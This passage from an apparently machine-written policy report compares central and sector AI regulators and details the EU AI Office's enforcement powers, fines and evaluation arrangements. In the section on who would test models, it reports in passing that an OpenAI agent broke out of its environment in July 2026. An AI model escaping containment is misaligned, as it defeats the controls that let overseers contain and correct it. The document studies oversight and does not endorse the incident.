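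The last objection is that a central body will widen its own remit. Calo insisted that his commission should advise and not enforce, at least at first. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that it would stay advisory, citing earlier bureaucracies. Calo's own paper partly supports that doubt. He wanted the commission to be the start of an agency that could eventually regulate robotics, and one of his precedents was the Federal Radio Commission of 1927, which grew into the Federal Communications Commission.

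Remits can also shrink, as when bias was removed from the British institute's agenda in 2025. EU legislators decided to give the AI Office more systems to supervise through the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission, which includes the Office, proposed the change. A body cannot enlarge its own legal powers, but it may be well placed to persuade the people who can. A legislature worried about this can list the body's tasks in the law and make its powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

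Some opponents of a central regulator object mainly to delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the lives lost while the FDA delayed useful drugs. This is an argument against requiring approval before release, and it would apply equally if many sector regulators did the approving.

### A central unit that serves the regulators

Calo began with Toyota customers' allegations that their cars had accelerated by themselves. Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The department's road safety agency lacked the expertise to analyze the software, so it asked NASA for help while keeping its own legal responsibilities. NASA's engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo did not think NASA could keep doing this, and he wanted a permanent group of engineers and lawyers whom any agency, legislature or court could consult.

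In a hybrid system, a central unit studies the technology and the sector regulators decide what to do about it. Suppose hospitals want a general-purpose model to help decide which patients doctors should see first. The central unit would already have measured how often the model produces made-up facts, how easily users can manipulate it and whether the latest update changed its behaviour. The health regulator would ask for a trial on real patients' records, decide how many errors were acceptable and enforce that limit. If a bank later wanted the same model for handling complaints, the financial regulator could start from the same measurements, so the state would pay for them only once.

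The same arrangement suits reports of accidents and near misses. Guha and colleagues recommend a reporting system for AI, partly because it needs few technical staff, and note that the FDA and the aviation regulator run similar systems. If a health regulator and a financial regulator each receive one report of a strange failure, only somebody who reads both can notice that the same model caused the two failures.

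Under the hybrid, each regulator still needs two or three people who can read the central unit's test results and notice which tests are missing. The unit will also have a queue, and somebody has to decide whether the health regulator's request goes ahead of the financial regulator's. After an accident, the regulator may blame the tests while the unit blames the regulator for misreading the results, so they should agree in writing beforehand who is responsible for what.

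A purely advisory unit also leaves developers unregulated. Calo's commission could have warned about a dangerous model that belonged to no sector, but it could not have stopped its developer from releasing it.

### One lead authority for each company: the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives each company one lead regulator for cross-border cases, the data protection authority of the country where the company has its main EU base. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have that base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority for much of the industry. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If it rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute.

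The case against WhatsApp shows how slow this process could be. The Irish authority opened its investigation in December 2018 and sent out a draft decision two years later, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other authorities objected, and in July 2021 the Board told the Irish authority to reassess the amount. That September, 33 months after opening the investigation, it fined WhatsApp €225 million, four and a half times the maximum it had proposed.

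The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, calculated in 2021 that 98 per cent of the 164 major cross-border cases referred to the Irish authority were unresolved. The authority later made some large decisions, including fining Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023. The EU has since adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations, generally 15 months, but they apply only from April 2027.

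Christoph blames the GDPR delays on splitting enforcement among 27 authorities, some of them short of resources, and sees an advantage in letting the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models directly. He is probably right about the fines, but the GDPR is limited evidence for a single AI body. All 27 authorities specialised in data protection, so their record shows what can happen when countries divide one speciality between them. It doesn't show how well medical or financial regulators would oversee AI.

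The companies did have a single counterpart in the Irish authority, but its workload depended on where companies had chosen to settle, while the Irish government controlled its budget. Having one authority for each company works only if that authority's staff grow with its caseload. A Brussels office's workload would not depend on where companies settle, but a unit of 40 people could still build up a backlog.

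### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government proposed that existing regulators oversee AI using the powers they already had, without a new AI regulator or AI law. They would apply five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. A team in central government would look for gaps.

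In February 2024 the government gave the regulators £10 million to prepare for this. An equal split among a dozen regulators would have given each about £830,000, enough to employ eight specialists for a year at £100,000 each including overheads. The AI Security Institute's current funding is £66 million a year, or about £10 million every eight weeks. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee called the regulators' £10 million clearly insufficient, especially compared with what the leading developers earned in Britain alone. It wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if the plan did not work.

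Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. After Labour won the election that July, the King's Speech, which sets out the British government's planned laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Bond's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

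The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, none of which would add to the regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One of them, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would temporarily relax existing rules so companies could test AI and other new products. DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) concluded that the government had chosen to deal with AI through reforms in each sector. In November 2023, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced a bill for a standalone AI regulator, but IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law.

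Andy Burnham's government, in office since July 2026, has sounded more willing to act. "We will legislate wherever necessary," the AI minister said on 12 October (Narayan, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The Cabinet Office announced the same day that the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, and would look at how to get serious incidents and near misses reported (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

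The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A few days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for an international agreement at the end of November. He did not announce an AI bill. In early December 2026, Britain therefore still had no general AI law and no regulator with specific powers over the developers of advanced models.

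In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Britain's early child labour laws achieved little until 1833, when the state created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a good argument for building expertise, but the AI Security Institute, unlike the inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

The British government gave sector regulators little money to oversee AI, so their record does not prove that they are unable to do it. The FCA could review advanced AI partly because the firms it regulates pay for it through fees. A regulator that depends on a government grant would find this harder. Unless regulators get more money, people are likely to get decent protection only in rich sectors.

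### Sorting the tasks

Policymakers can decide who should handle most oversight tasks by asking whether the answer would be the same in every sector. One central team should test whether a model can write working malware, because that does not depend on who bought it. The health regulator should decide whether a model is accurate enough to help with a diagnosis, since that depends on the patients and on what doctors would do without it. If no existing regulator has power over the company, the legislature has to give that power to somebody, and the central body is usually the best candidate.

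| Task | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Centre |
| Checking developers' safety reports | Centre |
| Supervising developers for risks that belong to no sector | Centre, with legal powers |
| Deciding whether a model is good enough for a particular use | Sector regulator |
| Investigating a bank or hospital that misuses AI | Sector regulator, with technical help from the centre |
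| Collecting incident reports | Sector regulators for their own firms, with copies to the centre |

A large sector regulator may still want its own evaluation team. On the assumptions used for the AI Office, each employee does 3.75 person-months of evaluation work a year, so one thorough evaluation a year would take 12 or 13 people, using the low estimate of the work involved. A regulator that cannot hire that many people, or would not keep them busy, should borrow evaluators from the central body and employ a few people who understand the results.

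## Giving a central body legal powers: the EU AI Office

The AI Office has had its powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so there is much more law than practice to describe.

### An office inside the Commission

The 2024 decision placed the Office inside a Commission department, so the Office has no separate legal identity. Freshfields' *Understanding fines under the AI Act* explains that only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and that it entrusts this work to the Office. The Office's staff investigate and write the drafts, but a fine is legally a decision of the Commission, whose 27 members are politicians nominated by national governments.

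An independent agency would have been difficult to create under EU law. In its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice limited how much discretion the EU institutions can give to other bodies, and it has only partly relaxed that limit since. Deciding that a model is too dangerous to sell takes a lot of discretion, so developers might well have challenged an agency's first serious decision on that ground alone. The Commission also has decades of experience in fining large companies under competition law, and it already employs lawyers who can defend such decisions in court, whereas a new agency would have had to hire them.

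The main argument against the arrangement is that the Office also works on the Commission's goal of building more AI in Europe. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises advice from more than 100 experts on how Europe could develop the most advanced models and secure access to foreign ones. The experts counted regulatory strength among the assets that give Europe leverage. They were not speaking for the Commission, but a developer who reads their advice may wonder whether the Office's next request for documents is about safety or about securing European access to the developer's models.

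The politicians in charge also have to promote both safety and innovation. In a speech in October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the two were equally important and described plans for more public investment in European companies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). A month earlier, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had called for slower development of the most advanced models and promised new ways of financing European start-ups (Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026)).

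It is hard to predict which companies this would favour. The Commission might be lenient with Mistral, the French developer, or with the American companies because so many European businesses depend on their models. There is no public evidence that industrial policy has changed an enforcement decision, but the Commission has made few such decisions after four months.

Foreign pressure is a more immediate problem. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under another digital law, the Digital Markets Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. The commissioners who would adopt an AI fine are also responsible for trade with the United States. An independent agency would have more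 formal protection from this pressure, but a large fine on an American company would cause a dispute whoever imposed it.

The Court of Justice can correct a fine that is too high, but it is much harder to get a court to correct the Commission's failure to open an investigation. Industrial policy or trade pressure would be most likely to influence whether the Commission investigates at all. A government copying the EU's arrangement could reduce this risk with little effort by separating the supervisors from the staff who promote the industry, and by requiring the body to publish its reasons when it closes a case.

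### What developers must do, and which models count

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers have extra duties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini: they must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission says the risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

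Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline has limited importance because nearly all of the most capable models are newer.

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and its published answers to common questions mention a model's autonomy and use of tools as possible reasons. The Commission can change the threshold without waiting for Parliament and the member states to amend the Act, which is sensible because the number will go out of date.

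### Alerts and requests for information

The Office can learn about a problem from companies that build on a model, whistleblowers (who have their own reporting tool), or the Scientific Panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

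Under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs votes from a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes with 60 members. This protects companies from an alert raised by a single alarmed expert, but it could also delay a warning about a risk on which experts disagree, such as loss of control. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers but does not have to. If it chooses to use them, it only has to inform the AI Board first.

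The Office can act without an alert. It usually starts with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a provider discuss the provider's safety measures. The European Commission describes these as the first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers when they are not enough. Dialogues are quick, and a company may explain things in a meeting that its lawyers would not let it put in writing. But outsiders cannot see what the Office asked for or what it accepted.

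The next step is a request for information under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documentation providers must keep and anything else it needs to assess whether they comply. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

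The Office sent its first requests in August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That title could mislead a provider, because a company may ignore a simple request about the AI systems that the Office supervises, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. For models, Article 91 obliges the provider to answer, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

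A provider could still argue that a request goes beyond what the Act covers. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) say that the Act's exemption for research covers a developer's internal testing. If the courts agreed, the Office could have trouble demanding information about some of the most dangerous things a model does, because they may happen before release.

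### Access to the model

If the documents are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It must consult the AI Board first but does not need the Board's approval.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model) and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording left open how much access testers would get, because an API is enough only for black-box tests. White-box tests require the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. With the weights, testers can also remove the safeguards to see how the model behaves without them.

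In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August 2026, the Commission settled what access it can require when it evaluates a model. Access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission must specify what it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, such as speed, so that a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

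The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work. This matters because a provider that knew the test questions could train the model to pass the test, and the evaluators would then learn little from testing it again.

Industry and campaigners disagreed about the draft of these rules. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the broad access and called the clarifications meaningful. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, criticised the weak protection of business secrets and the Commission's discretion over what to redact, and wanted more time to object to disclosure.

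Disclosure is a problem because a company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence, which may include another company's secrets. Under the final rules, a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file, but the accused company's own employees cannot. If the Commission wants to disclose something that a document's owner considers confidential, the owner has one week to object. That is short for a dispute over, say, how a rival trains its models. CCIA Europe has a point about this, and a longer period would not have weakened the access to models that evaluators need.

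### Orders, commitments and emergencies

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. Withdrawal works best for a model that runs on its developer's computers. If the weights are public, the developer can stop offering them but cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded.

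Read literally, the Act makes it easier for the Commission to take a model off the market than to tell its developer to carry out a missing risk assessment. The Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but the list leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a model's withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate".

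The omission may be a drafting mistake, since a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) refers to enforcing providers' obligations in general (Springlex, 2024). The Commission can also work around it by fining a provider, or threatening to fine it, for breaching Article 55. Anyone copying the Act would still do better to add Article 55 to the list.

Before requesting measures, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. This approach suits AI fairly well, since the developer usually knows better than the Office which fix will work. But the Office might accept a vague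 promise because it cannot judge a precise one.

The Commission can reopen a case if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if it gave the Commission misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. This last ground is useful when developers update their models every few weeks.

In emergencies, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures even before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the market. This is potentially the Office's most important power, because it does not require a completed evaluation.

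It may also be the easiest to challenge. Articles 90 to 93 and Article 101 do not mention interim measures. The Act requires the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, and a provider could argue that a power to block a product is neither. The Commission would probably reply that it can already request a withdrawal and is only setting rules for doing so quickly. Putting the power in the Act would have been safer.

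### Fines

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies when a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, fails to carry out a requested measure, or refuses access to a model.

Article 101 does not set a lower maximum fine for withholding information or access than for other violations. Christoph wrongly puts the maximum at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures come from Article 99, and a table in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that they apply to companies that give misleading information to national authorities or to the private bodies that certify products.

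If the maximum fine were 1 per cent for withholding documents and 3 per cent for the violation they revealed, a guilty company might save money by withholding them. Setting the same maximum for both reduces that incentive.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of a little over $400 billion in 2025. In a decision adopted in 2026, the Commission could fine it up to 3 per cent of that, or about $12 billion, for a violation. Freshfields reads the law as counting the whole group's turnover, so a developer inside a large company cannot reduce the fine by citing its own lower sales.

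The fixed amount matters more for small developers. Any company with a turnover below €500 million faces the same maximum fine of €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover would be less than that. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be 30 per cent of turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to go that far.

A fine would probably be well below the maximum for large companies too. Google's €890 million fine under the Digital Markets Act was about 0.25 per cent of Alphabet's turnover, although that law allows up to 10 per cent. The AI Act's maximum is lower than the 6 per cent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the 4 per cent in the GDPR.

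Before fining a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can see the evidence and can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the violation to act. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, plus any time spent in court.

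Article 101 does not clearly give the Commission the power to impose periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply. It mentions them only when explaining how to set their amount. A company that has decided to pay the fine and keep its model closed to inspectors may therefore have little financial reason to change its mind, unless the Commission starts another case.

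### Supervision through the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice of July 2025 provides that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to write down how they will manage systemic risks and to report to the Office on each new model the chapter covers. The Office can then compare what a company did with what it said it would do, which is much easier than proving that the company failed to manage risk "appropriately".

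Signing the Code is voluntary and does not protect a company from investigation. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to explain themselves in more detail. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This will normally help signatories, but a company that knowingly broke a commitment may find it harder to claim it was merely careless.

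Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code of practice by the end of July 2026, but Meta had not. xAI, which develops the Grok models and which Soares calls X, had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and xAI have the same legal duties as the other companies, but they have to show in their own way that they fulfil the parts of the Act covered by the chapters they did not sign.

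The Code may bind model providers more than its voluntary status suggests. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, writes that the Office now expects them to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If officials use the Code as their checklist for every provider, refusing to sign would mostly mean extra paperwork.

Using the Code as a common standard is efficient for a small office, which could not negotiate a different standard with every developer. It also gives a document that no parliament voted on considerable influence over how the law is interpreted. Developers helped draft the Code, so its requirements are likely to be more workable but less strict. Whether the Office treats the Code as a minimum or as proof of compliance will matter more than who signed it.

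### Who would test the models

The safety unit has about 40 people, so the Office will need outside help with most thorough evaluations. It has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with a separate contract for testing the safety and security of AI agents. It can also create a standing list of independent experts through an open call.

An evaluator must be independent of the developers. The Commission has to consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with the provider being evaluated or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint someone with such a contract, which is probably realistic given how few people are qualified. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. A government with a larger pool of experts should exclude anyone the company has recently paid.

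The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. The Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The environments have to prevent people from stealing the weights and the model from breaking out, as OpenAI's agent did in July 2026. For some tests, it may be safer for evaluators to work on the developer's computers than to bring the weights to Brussels, and the implementing regulation allows this.

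The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the Commission plans an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models' hacking abilities. It should be operational in 2027. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's research centre will also create a platform for testing AI in simulated networks. Until these exist, the Office will depend heavily on contractors and developers' infrastructure.

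Alessandro Abate, the lead scientific adviser, will support this work. He specialises in the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems, which fits the job well. His remit also includes innovation and adoption. One adviser can reasonably cover both, but it would be better if the person who helps decide whether a test is strict enough did not also have to consider how quickly Europeans adopt the product.

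### How fast enforcement might go

The Digital Services Act is the best guide to the pace of enforcement because the Commission enforces it directly against very large platforms, several of which belong to companies that also develop AI. Its rules began to apply to the first of these platforms in late August 2023. The Commission imposed the first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X, formerly Twitter. The last column of the table applies the same intervals to the AI Office's powers.

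| Step | Case against X | Time since the rules applied | Same interval from 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission opens formal proceedings | December 2023 | Almost 4 months | Late November 2026 |
| Commission sends preliminary findings | July 2024 | 10 and a half months | June 2027 |
| Commission imposes a fine | December 2025 | 27 months | November 2028 |

The Office sent its first formal requests within four weeks of getting its powers, but as of early December 2026 the Commission does not seem to have announced formal proceedings against a model provider. That is not a long delay, given that the Office has fewer staff than the team that enforced the Digital Services Act. Christoph notes that the team also had years of experience with competition cases. They could see much of the evidence by opening a platform's website, whereas the Office has to ask for most of what it needs.

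Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A Commission official told Soares that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. These positions are compatible as long as companies believe that the Office could move from dialogue to enforcement.

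A fine after 27 months would do little about a dangerous model, which its developer would probably have replaced several times by then. The Commission got faster results in another case under the Digital Services Act. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. By August TikTok had promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently, and the Commission had made the promise binding.

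The AI Office can use the same combination of interim measures and binding commitments. But the Commission could understand TikTok's reward scheme by reading a description of it. To threaten an AI developer as credibly, it would need to know within days what was wrong with the model, which depends on already having evaluators and a secure place to test it when the emergency begins.

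## Dividing the work between Brussels and the member states

The AI Office supervises models, but most of the AI Act's rules apply to the systems that companies build with them, and national authorities supervise most of those systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing note from the European Parliament's research service, calls this arrangement a hybrid model. It cites researchers who think that national authorities still dominate and that enforcement may be uneven as a result.

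### National authorities, the data protection supervisor and the advisers

Much of the national work concerns high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI that organisations use in sensitive decisions such as hiring, or that keeps a product such as a medical device safe.

Each member state needs two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority deals with systems already on the market, and can demand documents, evaluate systems and fine companies. A country can have several market surveillance authorities, but one must be its single point of contact.

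The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, enforces the Act when those institutions use AI. So the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, doesn't have to investigate the Commission over a chatbot the Commission gives its staff.

The Scientific Panel advises national authorities as well as the AI Office. Countries may have to pay for the advice, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set their fees at the rate the Commission pays. For a small country that cannot hire evaluators, the panel is probably the quickest way to get an expert opinion, though its 60 members can give only limited help to 27 countries and the AI Office.

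The Advisory Forum, which represents companies, start-ups, campaigners and academics, advises the Commission and the AI Board. Like the Scientific Panel, it cannot order a company to do anything. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum held its second meeting on 16 November 2026 and elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Members discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents.

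### The AI Board

Malta's representative on the AI Board has the same weight as Germany's. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attend as observers.

The Board discusses the Commission's guidelines and draft rules, and its sub-groups let national authorities compare their practices. The European Commission's list of documents the Board has endorsed includes one, written with the EU's medical devices group, that answers common questions about how the AI Act fits with the laws on medical devices. This helps manufacturers who would otherwise have to ask two regulators. The Board also advises on innovation policy and international partnerships.

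The Board's influence is greatest over codes of practice. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when deciding whether a code is good enough. The Board has so far agreed with the Commission on two codes, one for general-purpose models and one for labelling AI-generated content.

Article 65 of the Act requires a two-thirds majority of the representatives to adopt the Board's rules of procedure. In practice, the Board seems to prefer consensus. Minutes published by the European Commission show that it approved the terms of reference for a set of sub-groups by consensus.

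The AI Board cannot fine a company, give orders to a national authority or settle a dispute between two of them. The European Data Protection Board could make the Irish authority reconsider its WhatsApp fine, but the AI Board could only offer an opinion in a similar case. If one country bans an AI system and another country's authority objects, the Commission decides under Article 81.

The Board took more than two years to agree on how to choose its chair. Its first rules of procedure, published by the European Commission (2024), rotated the chair every six months among Hungary, Poland and Denmark, and gave the Board until 1 January 2026 to agree on a permanent arrangement. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the countries could not agree in time and that the rotation was expected to continue until mid-2026. It lasted longer, and Ireland chaired the Board's tenth meeting on 18 November 2026. At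 that meeting, the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for a two-year term. The rules will apply from the next meeting, which Uuk expects in early March 2027.

The Board has met twice in every half-year since September 2024, so a chair who served six months had two meetings at most. At the same pace, an elected chair will have about eight. That should be enough to start and finish a piece of work, although the chair will have no more power over national authorities than before.

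At the Board's tenth meeting, countries compared their experience of market surveillance, banned practices, staff training and schemes for trying out new systems. They also heard about industrial AI, help for smaller companies and tests of self-driving vehicles. With four meetings a year and an agenda that wide, the Board can't spend much time on differences in enforcement, so the sub-groups will have to do most of that work.

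### How the Omnibus moved the line

Under the original Act, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, dates the change to 2 August 2026.

The Office now has sole responsibility for two groups of systems. One consists of systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. The other consists of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever developed the model. Within the first group, national authorities keep:

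- systems related to products that already fall under EU product law, such as medical devices, toys and machinery;
- systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems used in the administration of justice.

The second exception does not cover biometric systems, which are in a different point of the Act's list, so the AI Office supervises a developer's own biometric system unless another exception applies. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, mistakenly describes the second exception as covering them.

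None of the exceptions applies to AI in very large platforms. Read literally, the law would have the Office supervise a system there even if a national authority would supervise the same system anywhere else. This will rarely matter, but it could surprise a platform company that moves into health or financial services.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal covered the platforms and systems whose provider had also developed the model. The Council, where national governments sit, widened "the same provider" to include companies in the same group. This was sensible, because a developer could otherwise have avoided supervision by Brussels by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries.

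Parliament's main demand was that sector laws, rather than the AI Act directly, set the rules for AI in a long list of regulated products. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that the Council resisted and that talks broke down over this. Even Parliament's own lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, warned that a complete shift would split the Act into twelve separate sets of compliance rules. The final agreement moved only machinery to sector law, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57.

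National governments were therefore willing to give up some supervision of the largest technology companies, but they kept the areas closest to the state and to their existing regulators. This fits the division of tasks between a central body and sector regulators fairly well. The main oddity is that the dividing line depends on who made a system as well as what it does.

The Office also has stronger powers over these systems than over the models inside them. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If the company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the Office, with the police if necessary. The Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. The Act's articles on models do not mention searching premises or clearly allow periodic penalties.

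The Office may use what it finds for any purpose under the Act. An inspection of a chatbot could therefore produce evidence about its underlying model, although a developer would probably argue that the Office was getting around the limits on its powers over models.

The Omnibus says the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but without prejudice to the budgetary procedure, so it guarantees no money. A recital calls for enough permanent staff, though the Office has been recruiting on contracts of at most six years. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules and borrow investigators from national authorities that agree to lend them.

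### One model in three products

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. A software firm uses the same model in a tool that ranks job applicants. A social network uses the model for an assistant in its app. The network has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold at which the Commission can designate a platform as very large.

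The AI Office supervises the developer's duties for the model in all three cases. The authority that supervises the finished product varies, and the authority that supervises an organisation using the product can vary too.

| Product | Authority for the company that provides it | Authority for a separate organisation that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | AI Office | National authority |
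| Another firm's recruitment tool | National authority | National authority |
| The assistant in the very large platform | AI Office | National authority |

If the chatbot fails to tell people they are talking to a machine, the AI Office deals with the developer. If a law firm uses the chatbot in a way that breaks the Act, the firm answers to its national authority. The two authorities may then be investigating the same conversations.

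Recruitment tools will often be high-risk. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a tool can be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision, because the classification depends on how much the tool influences that decision. Most duties for such tools apply only from December 2027, but certain kinds of emotion recognition at work are already illegal.

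Once those duties apply, the national authority might find that the tool marks women down and suspect that the fault is in the model. It cannot investigate whether the developer complies with the rules for models. If it has tried and failed to get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days under Article 75 to supply what the Office considers relevant. It can also ask the Commission to enforce the rules for models, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* notes. The procedure is reasonable, but it depends on whether national officials can tell a fault in a model from a fault in the software around it.

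If the developer bought the software firm, supervision of the tool would pass to the AI Office even if the tool did not change, because the two companies would belong to the same group and recruitment is not one of the exceptions.

An employer might also use the ordinary chatbot instead of the tool to rank applicants. Under Article 25, an organisation that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can become the provider. The employer would then take on the provider's duties, and the national authority would supervise it. The developer would have to supply documentation and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out turning its chatbot into a high-risk system, which most developers will presumably do.

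The platform's assistant raises a different problem, because another Commission team already supervises the platform under the Digital Services Act. Oversight of the assistant starts with the platform's risk assessment under that law, but the AI Office can still investigate whether the assistant breaks the AI Act.

### How many countries are ready

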